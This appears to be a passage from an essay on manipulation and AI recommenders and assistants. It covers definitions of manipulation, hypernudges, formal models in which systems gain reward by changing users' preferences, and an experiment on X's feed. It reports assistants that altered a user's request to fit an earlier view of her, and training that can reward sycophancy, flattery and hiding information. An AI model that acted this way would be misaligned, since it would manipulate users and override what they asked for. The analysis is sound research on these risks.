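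Some nudges may also be manipulative, because Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as an influence that keeps people's options open and doesn't significantly change their economic incentives, whatever its effect on their thinking. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice.

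Defining manipulation as all influence between persuasion and coercion is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes counterexamples such as graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview. Both can sway people without giving them new information, and few would object to either.

### Three definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a vulnerability in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. The vulnerability may be a common bias or something personal, such as a fear or a debt. They give the example of a psychiatrist whose advertisements reach people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst.

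Robert Noggle's 1996 account defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he makes him jealous without cause. For Noggle, what counts as falling short depends on the manipulator's view, whereas Anne Barnhill's later version requires that the person actually fall short, typically in ways that aren't in their interest.

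According to Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without regard to whether it will reveal to her any reasons she has for it. He may sincerely believe that such reasons exist. A car salesman who is sure that the car suits his customer still manipulates her if he flatters her simply because flattery sells cars. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but that word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan meticulously, so he calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

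### Four hard cases

| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly announced guilt trip | No | Only if the speaker thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes, if he would have used guilt regardless |
| Hidden default that benefits the user | Yes, if it exploits her inertia | Probably not | Yes, if the designer chose it only because it works |
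| True but selectively chosen fact | Yes, if she doesn't see why he chose it | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender that nobody designed to exploit anyone | No | No | Probably |

In Barnhill's example of a guilt trip, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Many people would call this manipulative, even though nothing about it is hidden. Noggle's 1996 account also has trouble explaining why it is manipulative, because Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover pressure that makes people act against their own better judgement, which would include this case if Janice still thought the trip was a good idea.

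Susser and colleagues suspect that when a target notices a manipulator's strategy, the manipulator tried to conceal it and failed. In their view, once she sees the strategy, she can take it into account like any other influence. Klenk doubts that seeing it is enough. In one of his examples, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who isn't planning to have children, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plans. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how well such advertising works, but if the advertising did work on her, her expertise wouldn't make it less manipulative.

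Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the customer spots it. Whether he manipulated her would then depend on how alert she was, and governments might educate users when they should be restraining companies. This argument is weaker than the examples. We blame a liar even when nobody is deceived, and Susser and colleagues can likewise blame the salesman for trying to manipulate the customer. Still, the examples are enough to show that covertness is better treated as a warning sign of manipulation than as part of its definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman take a similar view in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), calling covertness a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

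Suppose an employer uses a hidden default, enrolling new staff in a pension plan and counting on them not getting round to leaving it. On Barnhill's account, this isn't manipulation, because the savings will serve their interests in retirement. Klenk thinks designers like this employer often do manipulate. Even though such designers care whether people have reasons to save, they choose the default because it works better than explaining those reasons.

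Some manipulation may be justified. Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm, but that a benefit can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He was probably right to do it, though an honest way of helping her would have been better. Marcia Baron's view allows for cases like this one, and for others, such as bluffing in a game, where manipulation isn't wrong at all.

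All three definitions can cover the selective use of true facts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes that really happened. This matters for feeds because every video Ana saw could be accurate and the selection could still be unfair. Nobody can say everything, so selection isn't manipulative by itself. It becomes manipulative when someone picks facts for the fear they will cause, regardless of how relevant they are to the decision.

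### Manipulation without intent

The recommender is the hardest of the four cases to classify, because Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be intentional and Noggle requires it to involve an attempt. Carroll and colleagues examine recommenders along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A recommender trained to increase viewing has an influence incentive if, for example, it scores better by making its users more predictable. The system may never learn to act on this incentive, so the incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation. It isn't strictly necessary either, since an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance.

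Carroll and colleagues' definition of "intent" doesn't require consciousness. A system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Hal Ashton, a co-author of the paper, has proposed a more exact test based on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action will cause it, and benefit from it. Ana's feed probably fails on foresight, because it predicted only that she would finish videos about food, not that they would change what she wanted. A system that planned months ahead might foresee such a change and pass the test.

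Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. For example, a user may know that software chooses her videos, but not that finishing a workout clip led it to show her videos about food. Researchers can't measure covertness reliably by asking users, who may misunderstand the system or agree to whatever the question suggests.

To assess harm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Ana might otherwise have had no feed, a chronological feed or a rival company's feed, and her tastes would have changed somewhat in any of these cases. If we treated every change as harmful, we would have to object to a program that orders maths exercises to help a student learn.

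Carroll and colleagues don't turn the four dimensions into a definition. A definition that required intent would be hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure intent, and one that didn't would count a system as a manipulator even if it did something harmful only once while trying random options. They conclude that we can't rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it.

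When judging whether software manipulates people, it helps to consider the company as well. A program that tests notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase purchases may settle on a trick that no employee thought of, but the employees chose a rule that would keep any trick that worked. Baron argues that a person can manipulate through recklessness, by aiming to get his way without caring how. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) similarly suggests imputing intent from a designer's aims, a product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, much as the law treats negligence. This seems the most sensible approach to recommenders. A company that rewards engagement and never checks what produces it is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if nobody there wishes users harm.

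Assistants are less straightforward because they can offer reasons. Klenk (2021) suggested that machines might be unable in principle to aim at revealing reasons, since most of them couldn't represent causes. That is much less plausible of an assistant that can explain a lease and the arguments against signing it. But an assistant that can give reasons may still not leave the decision to the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models and found that some altered what a user had asked for to fit a view of the user formed earlier in the conversation. In a related experiment with 360 participants, an assistant supplied a letter suspending an arrangement when the instruction was to cancel it. Of the participants who received this letter, 75% sent it, and 11 of those said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

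Some of the others may have changed their minds for good reasons, so the 75% doesn't measure manipulation. The 11 are more troubling because they acted against what they said they wanted. Presumably no developer intended this behaviour.

### Nudges that follow the user

A default in a pension form is the same for everyone and doesn't change until someone rewrites the form. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argued in *‘Hypernudge’* that nudges based on large amounts of personal data are more powerful because they keep adjusting. She compared a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but if they ignore a direction from Google Maps, it gives them a new route from wherever they are.

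Yeung describes three kinds of adjustment. The system changes a person's choices in response to her behaviour and surroundings, sends data back to the company, which can use them for other purposes, and takes account of trends across the whole population. Such a system also works at a larger scale, since a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

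Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Personalisation alone isn't enough. One programme in American schools texted students about their financial aid applications, with different messages for those who hadn't started, were partway through or had finished. Mills doesn't count this as a hypernudge, because the messages changed only at set intervals.

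A hypernudge differs from a fixed default mainly in that it continues after a refusal, until the user accepts or leaves the service. When someone declines on a form to be an organ donor, Mills notes, no official follows up to ask for just her kidneys. Mills calls the hypernudge's persistence a burden of avoidance and adds two other burdens. Users struggle to understand a system that keeps changing, and they become subjects of its experiments. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread through posts, and critics objected that it hadn't told the users.

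Continuous adjustment also has advantages. A speed hump slows ambulances, and a message that encourages most people to save can encourage a few to spend. A nudge that responds to the individual could avoid both problems. Persistence isn't objectionable in itself. Google Maps is persistent, but the driver chose the destination and wants to reach it. Ana never chose a goal for her feed. If she can escape its influence only by leaving a service that her friends use, that influence may not be easy and cheap to avoid, as Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge requires.

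### The argument from autonomy

Drawing on Susser and colleagues and on Yeung, we can set out the case against personalised steering like this:

1. The steering is hidden from the user.
2. It works by using her weaknesses.
3. She would reject it if she knew about it.
4. So what she chooses isn't her own choice, and the steering violates her autonomy.

Most people have heard that feeds are personalised, so the claim that the steering is hidden seems out of date if it means that people don't know the steering exists. Klenk imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion, and who still comes away angrier at the left. Experiments have also found many nudges still work when people know about them. But a person can know that a system steers her without knowing what it is doing to her now. Susser and colleagues think she would need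 to know who is influencing her, by what strategy and why. Ana knew almost none of this, so the claim still holds if it is about the direction and method of the steering.

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known defence of nudging is that some choice architecture is unavoidable, so the people who design it might as well use it for good. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is on a packed subway car on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

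The reply works against Jones but is less effective against the cafeteria manager. Jones could have stood still, but a manager who knows how eye level affects diners has no neutral arrangement available, since even a random one would be a choice. The defence shows that someone must choose an arrangement, but it doesn't justify every reason for choosing one. If a company orders Ana's feed to stop her from leaving, it can't excuse this by pointing out that the feed needed some order. Sunstein himself doesn't think everything is permissible, and in 2025 he proposed a legal right against manipulation.

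Not every mental shortcut is a weakness. Trusting the first search result usually saves time, and Ana's interest in getting fit was a good reason to show her workouts. The premise is stronger when a company targets something that impairs judgement. Uber has shown drivers how close they were to an earnings target when they tried to log off. In 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

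Sarah Buss disputes the premise that the user would reject the steering. She argues that an autonomous person needn't reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. People also ask for influence, as those who set binding limits on their phone use did. One can reply that these people chose the influence or at least its purpose, whereas Ana chose neither. But this reply makes the premise a claim about particular people, true of Recoiling Ana but false of Settled Ana. Klenk and Hancock similarly argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

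Buss also denies that manipulation takes away a person's choice, because the manipulator usually relies on that person to make it. Susser and colleagues would answer that the person may be pursuing ends she didn't choose, for reasons that aren't her own. They think this is harmful even when she benefits. Someone who woke up free of a lifelong bad habit would be pleased, but might also be disturbed that he couldn't explain the change.

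That answer better supports the charge that the steering wronged her than the claim that her choice isn't her own. On most accounts of authenticity, Settled Ana's desire to diet is hers, however she came by it. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator uses a person's own capacity to reason as a means to the manipulator's ends, and a company could do that to someone who is happy with the result. The argument is stronger if it concludes only that the company wronged the user, because then it needn't assume that she would reject the steering.

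Ana has a reasonable complaint about the feed if the company chose its methods for their effect on viewing, without caring whether they showed her any reason to live differently. It is harder to object to the assistant's question about calories, since she could have said no. She has more reason to object that the assistant kept using the number for months after she answered, without asking whether she still wanted a target.

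## Why systems trained to satisfy preferences may change them

A company could answer Ana's complaint by saying that it only gave her what she wanted. This is the usual justification for recommenders, which are said to make people better off by estimating what they prefer and recommending items that fit. Engineers rely on the same idea when they test their systems. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), the dominant evaluation method scores recommenders on clicks and similar measures, and treats users' behaviour as the truth about their satisfaction.

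### Preference, choice and welfare

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that this justification has no coherent foundation. They classify it as a form of welfare consequentialism because it is based on recommenders' effects on people's welfare and assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. In their view, research on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and relies instead on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

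The justification assumes that a person's clicks show what she prefers, and that getting what she prefers makes her better off. Each assumption is easy to defend on its own, but the justification needs a single sense of "preference" that supports both. Clicks show her revealed preferences, but satisfying those may do her no good. She probably would benefit from having her considered preferences satisfied, but clicks are poor evidence of what those are.

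Recommenders may still help some people, since this criticism concerns the theory behind them. A company could make the more modest claim that its feed saves people time and that they keep coming back. That may well be true, but it gives the company no reason to treat a rise in clicks as a rise in welfare.

The justification is even harder to defend if a system can change what people prefer. The system can then raise its score either by finding items that suit a person's preferences or by changing her preferences to suit the items it offers.

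### A model of a person who changes

Engineers often model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model has a set S of possible states of the world, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), over a planning horizon of H steps. When the system serves a person, R represents what she wants and stays the same throughout.

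*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) allows the reward function R to change. Its dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. Each θ in the set Θ is a cognitive state the person could be in, with its own reward function R_θ, so the same video can score well in one state and badly in another. The transition function, T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), covers both the world and the person because an action can change both.

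Carroll and his co-authors define a cognitive state broadly, to include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods engineers use to learn what people want can't separate these things. As a result, some harmless changes count as changes in reward, such as no longer wanting a snack after learning that it contains an allergen.

In the model, a policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach.

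Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy π with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. The policy influences the person if P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) differs from P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop), which means that her states of mind would probably develop differently than without the system. A training objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences her. The definition deliberately includes side effects, so the system doesn't have to aim at the change.

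Inaction is much harder to define for a feed, which has to put something first, than for an assistant, which can stay silent. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, though they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

An engineer can include the person's state of mind in the state of the world, and the ordinary model will then run. But she still has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each step, and the ordinary model provides no basis for that choice.

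### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Bob, an invented user, dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a recommender can leave him alone or show him conspiracy videos, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Both versions of Bob have a view about each action:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | +10 | −100 |
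| Changed preferences | −100 | +100 |

The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy depends on which of his preferences count. It is never to show him the videos if his original preferences count, even once he has become a conspiracy theorist, and always to show them if his changed preferences count, even if he has stopped being one.

A recommender trained on engagement scores each step by how Bob reacts at the time, an objective Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Showing him conspiracy videos scores −100 the first time, because he still has his original preferences. That exposure changes him, so each later one scores 100. Leaving him alone throughout scores 10 a step. Over two steps, showing the videos totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. With a horizon of three or more steps, the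 highest-scoring policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

The result doesn't depend much on these numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for any finite model with two sets of preferences and no element of chance, in which the person can't change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without the change, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in changing someone is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. If the change loses 1,000 points and then earns one extra point a step, the system makes up the loss after about a thousand steps.

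Changed Bob gains far more points than original Bob loses, but that makes this the right outcome only if a point means the same to both of them. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her ordinary state of mind, and at 25 and 20 in her influenced state. In both states she would rather the system left her alone. The real-time objective still favours influencing her at every step but the last, because she scores everything higher once she has been influenced. This is like choosing between restaurants by comparing the ratings of two critics when one gives every restaurant five stars. Letting original Bob give his objection a larger score, so that it outweighs the later gains, wouldn't fix this, because changed Bob could raise his score too.

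The scores alone aren't enough to decide which Bob to listen to, as an example about exercise shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energised Diana. Others would say she is entitled to stay on the sofa when she is tired.

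Because the scores are the same, no rule that uses only the scores can protect Bob and also nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection that the model must be leaving something out, but doubt that designers could identify everything relevant and get people to report it. The missing information is largely what Christman and Mele thought important, namely how the person came to have the preference and whether her own judgement played a part.

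### Holding people to what they first wanted

A natural remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he then gave up conspiracy theories for some unrelated reason, the system would score best by turning him back into a conspiracy theorist, because it would still be scored by the preferences he had on the first day. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

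The same problem appears in the cooking video game Overcooked. A robot helps a player who likes delivering finished soups and doesn't care for handling onions, but who would enjoy onions more each time she delivered one. If the robot is scored by her initial preferences, that new enjoyment counts for nothing, so the robot does best by blocking her way to the onions so that she never acquires the taste. Under real-time reward, it would block the plates instead, because each soup takes three onions and a player who loved onions would have more to enjoy.

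Sheltered Ana would be in a similar position if a feed treated her December preferences as final. It might never show her anyone swimming, because swimming videos rank low in those preferences. Asking her again each month wouldn't necessarily help, because someone who has seen only one way of living is likely to repeat that she wants it, and the system would treat her answer as confirmation.

Scoring by initial preferences can even cause a change the person later regrets. In a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he won't pursue it without encouragement. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him.

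People sometimes ask for something close to lock-in, as those who set binding limits on their phone use did. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should obey, but Alice at least chose the restriction and knew what it was for, whereas the Overcooked player never asked the robot to keep her from the onions.

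### Planning less far ahead

Another remedy is to shorten the system's planning horizon so that it can't gain from changes that bring benefits only later. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic, planning only one step ahead. They also warned that the way engineers train a myopic system can accidentally lead it to learn that influence is rewarded. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) agreed that planning far ahead gives recommenders an incentive to manipulate preferences, but objected that even myopic recommenders can shift them systematically. It proposed designing capable systems to avoid undesirable shifts. In 2022 Carroll and three co-authors used simulated users' histories to infer their preferences and how those preferences changed. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) analysed how recommenders that learn by trial and error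 can benefit from changing their users.

Shortening the horizon removes some incentives. A system that planned one step ahead would leave original Bob alone, and it couldn't learn a scheme that took five steps. But its score would also leave out any later harm. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but disappoints the user, who then trusts the recommendations less. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also be long enough to reward a system for making its users addicted.

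Lengthening a system's planning horizon can therefore make a particular influence worthwhile and then, past some point, no longer worthwhile. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system earns 1 point per step for leaving the user alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the rewards eventually turning negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer would have to know these rewards in advance to choose a safe horizon, and a real system can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own rewards.

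It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would watch over the whole session. Although the program picked one video at a time, its predictions took later recommendations into account, because the length of a session depends on which videos come next. Each time engineers retrain such a program on data from its latest version, it moves towards the choices that a system planning the whole session would make. Carroll and colleagues show that it eventually reaches them if its predictions are accurate enough. Real predictions contain errors and real audiences keep changing, so this result doesn't establish how close YouTube's system came to those choices.

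### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Changing the horizon does not settle which of a person's preferences the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and each fails in at least one of the paper's examples. In the table, "the poet" refers to the man who wants to be a poet.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | How it fails |
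|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Show the videos, if the horizon is three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Show the videos | Disregards every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks people in, and pushes the poet into misery |
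| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the system | Leave him alone | Still pushes the poet into misery, and can't aim for better preferences than he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Rules out good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next step only | Leave him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
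| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose | Requires the designers to judge which preferences are right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But this objective rewards showing Bob the videos even when the horizon is one step, because Bob, once changed, gives +100 to the exposure that changed him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard training from human ratings resembles this objective. A rater scores an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed what she thinks. The model can earn a high score by being useful, but also by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison is loose because it depends on treating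 each fragment of text as a step that could change the rater's mind. If each whole answer counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, requires a policy π to be at least as good as having no system at all (π_noop), judged by every set of preferences θ the person could reach. Formally, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every such θ, where EU_θ(π) is the expected total that π earns by the preferences in θ. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the designer picks one that couldn't be improved according to one set of preferences without becoming worse according to another.

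The rule permits some influence. Taylor, another invented user, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Whichever career he chose, he would be glad he had chosen it, and every version of him agrees that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may encourage him towards either. Original Bob, however, would score any exposure to the videos at −100 and being left alone at +10, so he vetoes every policy that includes them. Tired Diana vetoes the trainer in the same way.

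Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself, even though changed Bob would hate it. More capable systems also face more vetoes, since a system that can change someone in more ways gives her more possible selves, any of whom can object. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable advice about conspiracy videos, but applied strictly it would also prevent an assistant from helping a smoker who didn't yet want to quit.

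One could instead give each of a person's selves some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that rational choice should combine the values of past, present and expected future selves. Suppose original Bob's preferences get weight w at every step and changed Bob's get 1 − w. Showing the videos is worth 100 − 200w a step, and leaving him alone is worth 110w − 100. The system leaves Bob alone only if w is above about 0.65. Weighting always gives an answer, but whoever sets the weight decides what it is. The sum also assumes, again, that a point means the same to both Bobs.

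Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but they aren't pessimistic. People help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones, and they usually do it acceptably. This is more encouraging for assistants, which can ask people what they think of a change, than for feeds.

### Regulating how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran propose a different aim, which they call constructive alignment. Instead of choosing one set of preferences to maximise, designers would regulate how a system affects the development of preferences. That development should meet five constraints: it should remain coherent, be endorsed by the person on reflection, rest on sound knowledge, have limits that guard against manipulation, and leave the person empowered when the future is uncertain. Kanwal and Tran don't object to shaping preferences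 as such. Schools, for example, deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and public health campaigns try to make people want cigarettes less.

These constraints cover much that reward functions omit, but they don't settle the difficult cases. Both Bobs may endorse their own preferences on reflection, so an endorsement requirement has to specify whose endorsement counts and when. Coherence can also be misleading, since Ana's life in December is very coherent, while someone who has just discovered something important about himself may be confused for months. A limit on manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, and the three main ones differ on whether a guilt trip counts. Engineers building such a system would also have to measure each constraint and decide which should take priority when two conflict.

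Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend this approach from one person to a population. They use equations and simulations to study what happens when everyone has an assistant anchored to their past values. Each person has values V, and her assistant has a model of them, M, which it updates by the rule M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t). A small λ means that the model is slow to reflect changes in her values. Her values move towards those of her neighbours, drift a little at random, and shift with experience by w(E − V), where E is the set of values that would serve her best in current conditions. The assistant adds a pull of α(M − V) towards its model of her values.

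If conditions change at a steady speed v, and we ignore the neighbours and the random drift, the equations imply that her values eventually lag behind conditions by (v/w)(1 + α/λ), compared with v/w without an assistant. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the assistant makes the lag five times as long. If the assistant updates ten times faster, the lag is only 1.4 times as long as without one. If λ is zero, so that the assistant always relies on its first impression, her values fall further behind for as long as conditions keep changing.

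The model can also produce what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A user's values and her assistant's picture of them can therefore both become outdated while she continues to trust it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed strength of alignment risks locking in outdated values, and that assistants should adapt.

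This is a useful warning about memory, and Ana's calorie target is a small example of an assistant acting on an old answer. But the pull towards people's past selves is an assumption of the model, so the model can't show that real assistants have this effect. It also counts fitting current conditions as success, so someone who resists a bad social norm is failing to adapt, though Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making ethical prescriptions and that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity.

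A quickly adapting assistant would avoid lock-in, but it would also adapt to Bob's new preferences as he got drawn into conspiracy theories. The equations can't capture the danger of real-time reward because they have no term for an assistant that earns more reward by changing what the user wants. Faster updating helps prevent lock-in but doesn't remove this incentive to influence users, which has to be addressed separately.

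### From an incentive to a deployed system

Bob's case proves that an objective can reward changing someone against his original wishes, but not that any company's recommender has learned to do this. Carroll and colleagues present their examples as proofs that each objective can fail, and they assume that the preferences and how they change are already known. They noted in 2024 that most deployed recommenders still optimised for the short term, and that it was an open question whether those trained to plan ahead had learned harmful long-term strategies.

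They consider clickbait and sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, consistent with their analysis. That is fair, but both are weak evidence that systems benefit from changing people. A program can produce clickbait simply because lurid headlines get clicks. In the clickbait example, the user becomes disillusioned and engages less, which is worse for the system. This change counts as an influence incentive only because the definition includes side effects. Sycophancy likewise requires only that people rate agreement highly, and some users do so even when the replies disempower them.

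To show that a deployed system acts on an incentive like the one in Bob's case, researchers would need to establish two things. The first is that the system changed people's preferences compared with what would have happened without it, which field experiments on feeds can test. The second is that the system chose its recommendations because the change helped it meet its objective. Researchers could test this, for example, by training two versions with different planning horizons and checking whether only the one that plans further ahead produces the change. Without this second step, they could not rule out that exposure alone changed users' preferences.

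Ana's year fits either explanation. A system that planned months ahead might have steered her towards food videos because people who count calories come back every day. But a system that predicted only whether she would finish the next clip could have led her along the same path, because each clip changed her slightly and the next prediction reflected that change. In that case, shortening the system's planning horizon wouldn't have helped her.

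## How ranked feeds affect attitudes and tastes

Field experiments test whether a feed changes its users by assigning real users to different feeds at random. The groups are alike on average at the start, so the feed is the likely cause of any difference between them at the end. Comparing heavy users of a feed with light ones doesn't show whether the feed changed them, because people who already hold a view seek out posts that match it.

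### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X users in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed with the newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

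Before the experiment, 3,759 participants (76%) used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In each case, they compared people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the group past about 5% of the others. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how uncertain each estimate is because of chance. Every estimate without a range is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

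| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
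| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one, did not change, and neither did party identification or life satisfaction. The attitudes that did change were about that summer's news. For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky (interval 1.8 to 13.0), and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7).

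These effects are modest, and several of the intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The direction of the effects fits what the algorithm promoted. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts by political activists were 27% more likely to appear, while posts by news organisations were 58% less likely. These results come from one company's feed in one year, and a feed that promoted different activists might have shifted people's views in the opposite direction.

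### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues found no sign that seven weeks without the algorithm undid any change it had caused in people's attitudes. The group that could switch the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that could switch it on, so a small effect would have been easier to detect.

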